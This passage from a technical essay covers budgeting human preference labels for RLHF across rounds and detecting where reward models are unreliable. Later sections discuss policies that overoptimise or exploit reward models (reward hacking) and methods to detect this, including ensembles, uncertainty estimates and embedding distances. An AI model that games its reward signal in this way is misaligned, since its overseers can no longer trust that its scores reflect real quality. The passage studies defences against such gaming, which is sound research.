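| Up to November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Up to December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy hardly changed after its drop in the first month. In December, a model trained on three older batches of labels predicted 61.9% of the new choices, and adding the December labels raised that to 74.2%. In conversations that annotators held themselves, adding them raised accuracy from 54.6% to 66.9%. Old labels were a poor substitute for new ones here, but they did no visible harm, since the December model was at least as accurate on the September batch as the September model had been. Nie and colleagues attribute this to consistent annotation guidelines.

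These results suggest a much lower carry-over than Wolf's, but we can't calculate a figure from them because the December model had more labels in total as well as fresher ones. Much more also changed between Meta's batches than between Wolf's rounds, as real users brought new topics and the product gained features such as image generation. Prompts can lose value with age too. When Meta trained two otherwise identical policies, the one trained on recent users' prompts had 10.6% greater depth of engagement than the one trained on older prompts. Carry-over may therefore be nearer Wolf's for a programme with a fixed set of tasks and nearer Meta's for one that serves a changing public.

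### Measuring carry-over in a programme

A team can use labels it already has to measure how much value its old labels keep. It trains one reward model on the previous round's labels and another on the same number of current labels, using the same starting checkpoint and settings. It then compares how often each model agrees with people on the current audit set. Finally, the team has to convert the difference in agreement into an equivalent number of labels.

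Suppose each round of the example programme supplies 3,600 training labels and 400 audit labels. A reward model trained on 1,800 old labels agrees with people on 66% of the audit set. Models trained on 450, 900 and 1,800 new labels reach 63%, 66% and 69%. The 1,800 old labels are therefore as useful as 900 new ones, so carry-over is 900/1,800, or 0.5. Comparing the old and new models' accuracy above chance at 1,800 labels would instead give 16/19, or 84%. That greatly overstates the old labels' value, because each additional label improves accuracy less than the one before. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's reward models also improved by roughly equal steps each time the number of labels doubled.

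With only 400 audit labels, the result will be very rough. When two models score the same n comparisons, the margin of error on the difference in agreement is

±1.96 √((d − δ²)/n)

where d is the share of comparisons on which the models choose different responses, and δ is the difference in agreement. If d is 20% and δ is 3 points, the margin is 4.4 points. Since each doubling of the labels adds 3 points in this example, carry-over could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4.

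Cross-validation narrows the range for carry-over without more labels. The team splits the 3,600 new training labels into halves, trains a model on each half and tests it on the other. The team can test the old model on all 3,600, because it was trained on none of them. Together with the audit set, that makes 4,000 test comparisons, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points and narrows the range to roughly 0.36 to 0.69. This works directly if the team chose the training labels at random. Otherwise the labels need the same weighting as an unevenly sampled audit set.

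A team will normally train on old and new labels together, so for planning it is more useful to know what the old labels add to the new ones. Suppose 1,800 new labels and 1,800 old ones together reach 70.5% agreement. On the curve above, reaching that level with new labels alone would take about 2,550. The old labels have therefore added as much as 750 new ones would, so their carry-over in the pool is about 0.4 (750 / 1,800). A team with enough computing time can also vary the mix of old and new labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides a template with five training sets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts had comparisons between responses written by the policy about to be trained.

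Labels that are two or three rounds old need to be tested separately. The accuracy of Meta's September model fell once and then levelled off, so a carry-over of 0.5 after one round won't necessarily become 0.25 after two.

If carry-over is low, a few hundred extra labels can help find the cause. The team has the previous policy answer current prompts, and its current annotators compare the responses. If the old reward model agrees with these annotators about as often as it did a round ago, the low carry-over probably comes from the change in the policy, not from the prompts or the annotators. If agreement has already fallen on these comparisons, a smaller policy update will not fix it, and the team should check how users' prompts and annotators' judgments have changed.

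## Dividing the budget between early and late rounds

A label from the first of five rounds can help train all five reward models, while a label from the last round can help train only one. If a label keeps half its value from each round to the next (a carry-over of 0.5), a first-round label is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.9 times as much as a fresh label used once. At a carry-over of 0.9 it is worth about 4.1 times as much, and at zero it has no advantage. A planner also has to weigh the harm a weak reward model does in early rounds against the harm it does at the end.

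A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that trained language models on the same total number of preference labels, divided unequally between rounds. The closest result comes from *RLTHF* (2025), in which people label selected examples from existing datasets over several iterations. By the fourth iteration, collecting the labels in batches beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2%, but the study did not compare large early batches with large late ones. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines the split between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, rather than the split between rounds. The experiments that vary the schedule of preference labels use simulated robots.

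### When early or late labels matter more

Early errors can limit what later labels correct. If the first reward model overrates length, most comparisons in the second round are between two long answers, and annotators who would prefer a short answer rarely see one. They can still say which long answer is better, but the reward model learns little about length.

This is most serious if each round continues from the previous policy, because an overoptimised policy may never recover, as happened in some of Wolf and colleagues' runs. A team that restarts from the base model loses only a round of computing time and the labels it spent on the bad policy's responses.

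Early labels are also less informative when both responses being compared are poor. A robot that starts by moving at random produces pairs of clips in which neither shows anything useful. A language model that already follows instructions produces more useful pairs, but on hard prompts both of its first-round answers may be wrong in ways that annotators cannot usefully rank.

Late labels cover the responses that the finished policy will give. They matter more when the policy or its users have changed a great deal, and when only the final policy will be released to the public, because errors in the intermediate policies then matter only through their effect on the final one. Labels from a very large first purchase may also be the programme's worst, because in the first weeks annotators are still learning the task and the team is still revising its guidelines.

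### Three schedules on simulated robots

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested the timing of labels directly in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with four simulated tasks. In two, a robot learns to walk, on two legs or four, and in the others a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. Instead of a human annotator, a program compared short clips of the robot's movements and always preferred the one with the higher true reward. The robot learned through PEBBLE, a method that collects labels in sessions throughout training and updates a small reward model after each session.

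The researchers kept the total number of labels fixed and compared three schedules:

- **Uniform:** every session has the same number of labels.
- **Decay:** the number is roughly proportional to T/(t + T).
- **Increase:** the number is roughly proportional to (T + t)/T.

Here t is the number of time steps so far and T is the length of one episode. Compared with the uniform schedule, the decay schedule put twice as many labels in the first session, and the increase schedule put half as many. Christiano and colleagues used a decaying schedule in 2017.

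Over ten runs of each, neither sloped schedule brought a large gain on most tasks, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the uniform schedule. They published learning curves without a numerical comparison, so it is hard to say how much better the uniform schedule was. The result gives no reason to prefer a sloped schedule, but it is only weak evidence that sloped schedules do worse.

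PEBBLE's design also weakens the arguments for both early and late labelling. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all of the robot's stored experience, so the policy does not keep learning from early scoring mistakes. Before the first labels arrive, the robot explores without reward and builds up a varied set of movements, which makes the early comparisons more informative. Labelling sessions were also frequent, as the standard settings allowed for ten on the walking tasks and 200 on the robot-arm tasks, and the simulated annotator never made a mistake. A language-model programme with five rounds offers far fewer chances for correction, so timing could matter more there.

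### Why a constant rate can favour early responses

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, argue for collecting more labels in later rounds than in earlier ones. They use a decision tree as the reward model because people can read it, but their argument does not depend on that choice.

The agent's recorded attempts at a task accumulate during training, and the algorithm draws pairs for labelling from everything recorded so far. A pair of early recordings is a candidate in nearly every draw, while a pair that includes a late recording is a candidate in only the last few. If labels arrive at a constant rate and the algorithm draws pairs at random, the expected number of labels on a pair is proportional to

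n_max / (m − 1) − 1

where n_max is the final number of recordings and m is the position of the later recording in the pair. With 100 recordings, the value is 9 for a pair completed by the 11th recording, 1 for a pair completed by the 51st, and 0.11 for a pair completed by the 91st. The early pair therefore gets 81 times as much labelling as the late one.

To correct this, Bewley and Lecue collect a batch of labels each time f new recordings arrive, and they draw only pairs that include at least one of the new recordings. The size of batch b is

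k_b = k_max × [f²(2b − 1) − f] / [n_max(n_max − 1)]

where k_max is the label budget. With 600 labels, 100 recordings and a batch after every ten, the first batch has 5 labels, the fifth has 54 and the tenth has 115. Three-quarters of the budget goes to the second half of the process.

The batches have to grow because each new recording can be paired with every earlier one. With language models, annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt from the current policy. If they label only current responses, each round adds about the same number of possible pairs, so a constant labeling rate covers every round equally.

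The bias returns if the team draws pairs to label from a pool of responses from all rounds so far. Over five equal rounds, a first-round pair would receive 2.28 units of labelling (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), and a fifth-round pair only 0.2. Restricting each round's draw to new responses removes the bias without changing the schedule.

Bewley and Lecue also ran a small test in which one of them supplied about 600 labels for each run. The tasks were crossing a maze to reach food and landing a spacecraft. In the first runs, all the labels came within the first 100 episodes. The agent then kept training with a fixed reward model, and its true performance gradually declined. On the landing task, the reward model had learned to reward closeness to the ground at any speed, and the agent came down too fast.

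They then spread the same number of labels over 300 episodes of the maze and 190 of the landing. The new reward model for the landing task penalised a fast descent, and performance did not drop on either task. However, each condition had only one run, and the second landing run had only ten episodes after the labels ended, which left little time for a decline to appear. The test supports collecting labels as long as the policy is still learning. It does not show that batches should grow, because batches grew in every run.

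### A front-loaded schedule

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, instead collect ratings often at the beginning of training and less often later. Their method, R4, trains a reward model on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" rather than on comparisons. The early ratings are meant to correct a reward model that starts from random values, and the longer gaps later give the robot time to adapt to each update, so that its next clips are more informative. Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, so random initial values are less of a problem for them.

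Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with and without the front-loaded schedule, and with and without a rule for choosing which clips to rate. On two of the three simulated tasks, R4 performed about as well without either. Either one alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. They also gave the schedule to competing methods that normally use a uniform one, including PEBBLE, and those methods did about the same or worse. These tests used simulated ratings. The paper's study with human raters used a fixed set of clips, so it did not test the schedule.

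The table applies the patterns to the example programme, which has 18,000 training labels after the team sets aside 2,000 for audits. It assumes that t grows by T in each round.

| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Decay | 7,880 | 3,940 | 2,630 | 1,970 | 1,580 |
| Increase | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
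| Bewley and Lecue | 720 | 2,160 | 3,600 | 5,040 | 6,480 |

Both increasing schedules give the first round fewer than the about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. On a budget of this size, that is a stronger objection to these schedules than anything in the robot experiments.

### A two-round model

Some simple arithmetic shows what would justify moving away from an even split. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. A team has B = 10,000 training labels and buys n₁ of them in the first round and n₂ in the second. Assume that a reward model's error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as sampling error does. The team wants to minimise

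1/√n₁ + w/√(n₂ + c·n₁)

where c is carry-over and w is the importance of second-round errors relative to first-round ones. Substituting n₂ = B − n₁ and setting the derivative to zero gives

n₁ = B / [(w(1 − c))^(2/3) + 1 − c]

If the result is greater than B, the team should buy everything in the first round.

| Carry-over c | Weight w | First round | Second round | Extra error from an even split |
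|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8,850 | 1,150 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4,790 | 5,210 | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 4 | 2,840 | 7,160 | 7% |

When labels expire after one round and both rounds matter equally, an even split is best. A carry-over of 0.5 shifts the best split sharply toward the first round, because each first-round label also counts as half a label in the second. With equal weights and a carry-over above about 0.57, the best split under the model is to spend the whole budget in the first round.

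At a carry-over of 0.5, giving the second round four times the weight almost exactly cancels the advantage of early labels. If labels expire and the second round also matters more, the team should save more than 70% of the budget for that round.

An even split is close to the best in all four of these cases. Where it adds 7% to the error, about 15% more labels would make up the difference. Extreme splits are riskier. A team that buys 8,850 labels in the first round ends up with nearly twice the lowest possible error if none of their value carries over and the second round matters four times as much. Buying only 2,840 at first when 8,850 would have been best adds 23%. Holding too much back adds less error here than spending too much early, which is an argument for keeping a reserve.

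The square-root assumption affects the figures but not their order. If each doubling of the labels brought the same gain, the best first-round purchases in the table would be 5,000, 10,000, 4,000 and 2,000 labels.

The model's most serious omission is path dependence. In the formula, first-round labels affect the second round only through the value they carry over. In practice, the first reward model also shapes the policy that writes the second round's responses. If that policy has gone badly wrong, the team will spend its second-round labels on responses nobody wants, and more labels may not correct the policy. Setting a minimum label budget for the first round is a crude way to allow for this.

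The formula also overestimates the value of a small reward-model dataset. With 5,000 labels in total, the last case in the table would put about 1,420 in the first round, which may be too few to train a useful reward model. The formula also assumes that carry-over is known and fixed, but the team cannot measure it until the second round, and a larger policy update will probably reduce it.

The same calculation extends to five rounds if labels lose the same share of their value each round. With 18,000 labels, a carry-over of 0.5 and equal weights, the best plan is to buy about 6,840 in the first round, 3,420 in each of the next three and 890 in the last. The purchases in the middle rounds replace the value that older labels have lost. The last purchase is small because those labels help train only one reward model.

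If the final reward model matters four times as much as each of the others, the best plan is to buy about 5,020 labels in the first round, 2,510 in each of the next three, and 5,460 in the last. Buying 3,600 labels in every round would produce 2% more error than this plan. If all the reward models matter equally, it would produce 5% more error than the best plan for that case. These small increases are consistent with the small differences between schedules on the simulated robots.

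### Buying labels only when uncertainty is high

A fixed schedule commits the budget before the team knows where it will need labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) propose requesting a label only when the existing ones leave too much doubt. In their theory, each response has d numerical features, and its true reward is a fixed weighted sum of them. For each new pair of responses, the algorithm calculates how the features differ and how well earlier labelled pairs cover that kind of difference. A person compares the responses only if the remaining uncertainty is above a threshold Γ.

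The requests eventually stop because each label reduces the uncertainty. In the simplest case, where every pair differs by one unit in a single feature, the uncertainty after n labels is about 1/√n. It falls below the threshold Γ after about 1/Γ² labels, which is 100 labels when Γ is 0.1. Covering d separate features takes about d/Γ² labels.

The threshold also has to be low enough to tell the best response from the others. Ji and colleagues set it at roughly Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest difference in true reward between a best response and a worse one. Substituting that into d/Γ² gives a limit of order

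d² / Δ²

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The number of training steps does not appear in this expression, so the algorithm could run indefinitely without going over the limit.

The bound explains why the demand for labels can level off, but it isn't useful for setting a budget. With ten features and a gap of 0.5, d²/Δ² is 400. With a gap of 0.1 and 4,000 features, which is plausible for a language model, it is 1.6 billion. Halving the gap quadruples d²/Δ², and the gap can be very small when two answers to the same prompt are both good.

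It also depends on a known, positive gap, a reward that never changes, and prompts that always come from the same distribution. Under less favourable assumptions, the number of labels needed keeps growing. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) cites a result by Sekhari and colleagues that, in the worst case, the number of labels must grow in proportion to T to keep the total reward lost through suboptimal actions to the order of √T over T steps.

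A change in people's preferences would undermine the threshold rule without warning. The rule's measure of uncertainty depends on which pairs people have labelled, not on whether they would still give the same answers. After thousands of labels, the measure is low for every familiar kind of pair, so the algorithm requests no new labels even if half of the old answers are out of date.

Changes in the policy are easier to detect, but only if the new responses have unfamiliar features. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model may produce responses whose features look ordinary. A language-based reward model also computes its own features, and retraining changes these features, so the record of what earlier labels cover can go out of date.

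One possible fix is to multiply the record of past labels by the carry-over c after each round. Holding uncertainty at the threshold then takes about (1 − c)·d/Γ² new labels per round, so the total grows with the number of rounds. The five-round model shows the same pattern of regular top-ups. This result is an inference from the theory, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Ji and colleagues also built a practical version for language models, which treats a small difference between two scores as a sign of uncertainty. On a fixed dataset of 62,000 comparisons, it used 32,000 of the labels and replaced the rest with the model's own predictions. The trained model averaged 59.0 on six general benchmarks, compared with 58.7 when trained on every label. Without these predictions, the average was about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels.

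The saving depended heavily on the threshold. Different settings used between 16,000 and 43,000 labels, and the lowest setting reduced the average to 58.1. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this version. Since the dataset never changed, the experiment also could not test how well the rule works under drift.

Human annotators also work better in batches than one comparison at a time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method collects unlabelled comparisons and sends them for labelling once a measure of the information in all comparisons so far has grown by a fixed factor since the last batch. With a single feature, this measure is close to a count of comparisons, so a factor of two might trigger batches after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons. Batches become less frequent over time, and several people can label each one in parallel.

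In ten simulated runs of a pole-balancing task, a version that labelled only the most informative comparisons in each batch achieved the highest reward. It also used far fewer labels than a version that labelled a comparison at every step. Like the threshold rule, this method doesn't account for changes in people's answers when estimating how much information it has, so a programme that uses either one still needs random audits.

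### A procedure with a reserve

A workable plan sets a minimum number of labels for the first round, schedules modest top-ups, and reserves the rest until an audit shows they are needed. The table shows one such plan for the 20,000-label example. Its proportions are a judgement based on the two-round model, and no experiment has tested them.

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Random audits, 400 in each of five rounds | 2,000 |
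| Comparisons of each new policy with the previous one, 400 each | 2,000 |
| Training labels in round 1 | 4,000 |
| Training labels in rounds 2 to 5, 2,000 each | 8,000 |
| Reserve | 4,000 |

**First-round minimum.** The 4,000 labels are about twice the minimum that Gao's results suggest. The team trains reward models on 1,000, 2,000 and then all the available labels, and measures how often each agrees with people on held-out comparisons. It should not update the policy until agreement reaches its standard, 70% in this example. If agreement is below that but still rising with each doubling, the team can draw on the reserve. If agreement has stopped rising, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the team should check the annotation guidelines and the size of the reward model.

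**Top-ups.** At a carry-over of 0.5, the first 4,000 labels are worth 2,000 new ones a round later, so a top-up of 2,000 restores the original stock. Once the team has measured the carry-over, c, in the second round, it can change the top-up to (1 − c) × 4,000, which is 800 labels if c is 0.8 and 3,200 if c is 0.2. The scheduled top-ups and the reserve together can maintain the stock through all five rounds if carry-over is at least 0.25. Below that, the team should plan fewer rounds or smaller policy updates.

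If the reward model normally agrees with people 75% of the time, the team could treat an audit result below 72% as a warning. With 400 audit labels, a reward model still at 75% would trigger the warning about 8% of the time, and one that had fallen to 70% would trigger it about 81% of the time. An 8% rate gives a 29% chance of at least one false warning over four rounds, so the team should confirm the result before spending much. To do this, it labels another 400 random comparisons from the reserve and acts only if agreement across all 800 is also below 72%. This reduces false alarms to under 2% per round and still catches a fall to 70% roughly three times in four.

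The comparison between policies is another trigger. If the reward model scores the new policy above the old one but people choose its responses less than half the time, the policy is probably overoptimised. If people actually preferred the new policy 55% of the time, its share would fall below half in only about 2% of tests with 400 comparisons. The team should go back to the previous policy before buying more labels, because labels on the failed policy's responses may be of little use once the team has abandoned it.

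**Releasing the reserve.** The team buys 1,000 labels at a time on the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model after each batch. How much this helps depends on why agreement fell. If the new labels are no different from the existing ones, using the entire reserve only doubles the stock, which would add about 3 percentage points in the previous section's invented example. The recovery can be much larger if the policy now writes responses, or users now send prompts, that the old labels barely cover. At Meta, the latest month's labels raised accuracy by about 12 points. A recovery of that size would show up in a fresh audit after one or two batches.

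The team stops releasing labels from the reserve when agreement in a fresh audit is back above 72%, or when 2,000 labels have produced no visible improvement. If agreement is still below 70% at that point, or the reserve has run out, the team stops updating the policy and keeps the last version that people preferred to the one before it.

The developer should normally use any reserve left at the start of the fifth round for that round's training labels, because there is no later reward model to train. The exception is when the reward model already agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. The developer must collect the final 800 audit and policy-comparison labels after the last update, because earlier labels don't evaluate the model to be released.

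## Detecting where the reward model is unreliable

An audit of 400 random comparisons shows how often the reward model disagrees with people, but it has too few labels to show which kinds of response cause the errors. To decide where to add labels, a team needs a score it can compute for every unlabelled comparison. One candidate is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several reward models trained on the same labels. Another is the distance between a new response and the labelled ones. Neither measures error directly, so the team has to check a score against human labels before using it to decide which labels to buy.

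### What disagreement measures

Suppose five reward models estimate the probability that a person prefers response A to response B. On one comparison they give 90%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 20%. On another they give 54%, 55%, 56%, 57% and 58%. Both sets average 56%, but the standard deviation is 27 points in the first and 1.4 in the second. The wide spread in the first set points to epistemic uncertainty, because the existing labels are compatible with very different answers. In the second, the models all agree on a near-even split, which suggests that people really are divided.

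*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a simpler measure of disagreement that counts each model's vote. If a share p of the models favours A, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the vote is even. This ignores how confident each model is, so a model that gives A a 51% chance of being preferred counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

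The spread of raw scores across reward models can be misleading, because two models whose scores differ by a constant still predict the same choices. Measuring the spread of choice probabilities, or of score differences between responses, avoids this problem.

### Making the members differ

Disagreement between ensemble members is informative only if their training allows them to differ. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, varied the members in two ways. They gave each copy of a pretrained language model a new final layer with random weights, then trained the whole copy. For each member, they also randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so the member learned from about half the labels. Varying the data improved the uncertainty estimates slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Shin and colleagues' simulated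 control tasks, different random starting weights were enough to produce varied reward models.

A third method adds a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each member's trainable part, and the sum is the member's prediction. Suppose the prior functions of two members give score gaps of 0.8 and −0.6 between A and B, while the labels imply a gap of 0.3. The trainable parts learn −0.5 and 0.9, so both members predict 0.3. On a pair unlike any labelled one, the trainable parts have not been trained to cancel the prior functions, so the members' predictions still differ.

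Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used a related method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They trained each ensemble member with a penalty that pulls it towards its own random starting weights. The penalty weakens as labels accumulate, so the data gradually overrides the initial differences between members.

### Full copies or many small heads

Ten full reward models take ten times the memory of one. A design that uses less memory runs the text once through a shared network and passes the result to several small output networks, called heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads on a frozen two-billion-parameter model. The heads had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the whole model took about 9 GB, against roughly 90 GB for ten copies. The variance of the ten scores for the same response ranged from 3 to 14, though some of it may come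 from constants that each head adds to all its scores, which do not affect which response scores higher.

The heads all receive the same summary of the text. If the backbone represents a well-argued answer and a merely confident one in almost the same way, no head can separate them, and the ensemble will show little uncertainty. As a compromise, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gives each ensemble member its own small set of trainable weights inside the backbone. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted overoptimisation better than linear heads on a shared backbone.

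### An epistemic neural network with 100 members

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, an index, that selects one of many possible reward functions. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built one on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its backbone converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, which feeds three kinds of head:

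- **One point-estimate head**, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It supplies the reward used to train the policy.
- **100 prior networks**, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Their weights are random and never change.
- **100 difference networks**, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. These learn from the labels.

Index 0 selects the point estimate. For an index from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of the prior and difference networks with that number. According to the researchers, the additional parameters make up well under 5% of the model's total.

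After each batch of 64 labels, training first updates only the backbone and the point-estimate head. It then freezes the backbone and updates each difference network separately on the same labels. Training these uncertainty heads therefore cannot change the backbone or the reward that the policy receives.

To measure uncertainty about a pair of responses, the system calculates the choice probability under each of the 100 indices and takes the variance. The researchers use this variance to select pairs for labelling. In one example from before any training, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment. Of the pairs available from 16 sampled answers, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and "positive" and "Neutral" had the highest. No labels had influenced these values, so the variance only reflected how differently the backbone represented the two answers.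 It becomes a measure of missing preference data as the difference networks learn.

A smaller ensemble may do nearly as well. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten heads with two hidden layers of 128 units on a frozen backbone. Larger ensembles improved their results, but the gains were marginal beyond a certain size.

### Bayesian last layers and dropout

A Bayesian last layer estimates the reward model's uncertainty with a formula instead of an ensemble. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the method calculates how precisely the labels determine those weights. It usually uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution of plausible weights as a bell curve centred on the trained weights.

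*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the method in terms of u, the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. For a linear head, the variance of the predicted score gap is

uᵀH⁻¹u, with H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the sum covers the labelled comparisons, pᵢ is the predicted choice probability for comparison i, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the initial uncertainty. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, λ is 1, and people have labelled 100 pairs that differ by one unit in the first number only, each with a predicted probability of 50%. The entry of H for the first number is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, and for the second it is still 1. A new pair that differs by one unit in the first number has a standard deviation of √(1/26), or about 0.2. One that differs in the second has a standard deviation of 1, because no label has tested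 that difference.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to a trained reward model with a head of about 512 parameters, so the training procedure doesn't have to change. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that each pᵢ depends on the current weights, so the whole sum needs recalculating after every update to the head.

The formula assumes that the embedding is right. If the backbone gives two responses the same embedding, u and the reported uncertainty are both zero, regardless of how people would compare the responses. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes an extension, Laplace-LoRA, that also covers uncertainty in the adapter weights inside the network.

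Dropout takes even less compute. It switches off a random subset of units each time the reward model scores a response, and the spread of scores over repeated runs serves as the uncertainty estimate. Shin and colleagues applied it to the last layer, but disagreement among separately trained ensemble members gave better results on their control tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites evidence that dropout approximates the true uncertainty poorly. Its method instead updates a normal distribution over a small number of directions in which the network's weights can vary. On control tasks, it was at least as well calibrated as four established methods and ran much faster. Zhou and Biyik did not test it on language models.

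Small heads or a Laplace approximation are a sensible starting point for a language reward model. Both take little enough compute that a team can test them on existing labels before choosing one.

### Distance from the labelled responses

Off-distribution detection ignores the reward model's predictions and looks at its internal representation. The team collects the embeddings of all labelled responses, calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far a new embedding z lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance is

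D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for length and one for the amount of information. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among the labelled responses, and their correlation is 0.9, because longer answers usually contain more information.

A long, informative answer at (2, 2) and a long, empty one at (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, 2.83. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

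- for (2, 2): (4 + 4 − 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2
- for (2, −2): (4 + 4 + 2 × 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 15.2/0.19 = 80

The informative answer has a distance of 2.1 and the padded answer 8.9, so the padded answer stands out. If the embeddings follow a bell curve, the squared distance D² has a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each number in the embedding. In this example, about 12% of labelled responses would lie at least as far out as the informative answer, and practically none as far out as the padded one.

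Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With 2,048 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a team with 4,000 labelled comparisons has only 8,000 responses to estimate them from. The team would normally compress the embeddings first or shrink the estimated correlations towards zero. It also has to combine the distances for the two responses in each comparison into one score, for example by taking the larger.

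In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic used the Mahalanobis distance to recognise unusual requests. A modified version separated harmful requests from ordinary helpful ones better than the standard version in every layer and model size tested. However, recognising an unusual request is easier than recognising a badly scored response.

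In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information that does not help predict preferences. To find badly scored responses, they then measured how far responses were from the starting model's. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were clear outliers across four language models and 15 datasets. In a direct comparison, ordinary distance and the angle between embeddings failed to separate these responses from the rest. The share of outliers rose sharply as policy training went on.

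In a standard reward model, though, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation, so a team can't add this distance to an existing reward model and expect the same result. Distance is also a poor guide to error when the policy is improving, because better answers may differ from the old ones. For example, an answer in a new format can be far from every labelled response and still get the right score.

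### Density and energy scores

A single bell curve fits poorly when the labelled responses form clusters, such as computer code, poems and medical advice. The mean may lie between clusters, where there are no labelled responses. Density methods estimate how many labelled responses lie near a new response, for example from the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour. They handle clusters better, but they still don't measure whether people's labels in that region agree with the reward model.

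Energy scores were developed for classifiers, where a high energy marks an input as unfamiliar. The energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated outputs. A reward model has only one output, r, so its energy is −r. This makes the score useless for detecting unreliable rewards, because it would flag the responses with low rewards and miss the overrated ones. A team could instead calculate an energy from the backbone's next-word predictions, but that would mainly detect unusual text.

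### Distance between policies

A large KL divergence between the current policy and the model that wrote the labelled responses is another sign that the reward model may be unreliable. The corresponding score for a single response is the log ratio from the KL penalty, with this older model in place of the starting model.

The choice of older model matters. The usual KL penalty measures distance from the policy's starting point, but the labelled responses may have come from elsewhere. In one experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), people had compared responses from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy in training was a different, smaller model, so staying close to its starting point did not keep it close to the labelled responses.

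After several rounds, the log ratio should compare the current policy with a mixture of the policies that wrote the labelled responses. Suppose half the responses came from policy 1 and half from policy 2. The current policy is ten times as likely as policy 1 to write a certain answer, and equally likely as policy 2. The log ratio is 2.3 against policy 1 alone but 0.6 against the mixture, because the labels on policy 2's responses cover answers of this kind.

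A large KL divergence from the starting model may reflect only a harmless change in wording, and the reward model can be unreliable even when the divergence is small. Picking the best of 16 responses moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses first more than half the time. All 16 candidates were ordinary samples from the starting model, so a score for unusual text would have flagged few of them.

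### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how far ensemble members differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each one as a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed about responses that one of them had picked as the best of many. Those responses still got overly high scores from reward models with the same pretraining as the one that picked them, and much lower scores from those with different pretraining. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining were also better for choosing summaries. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat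 the starting model's 90% of the time according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

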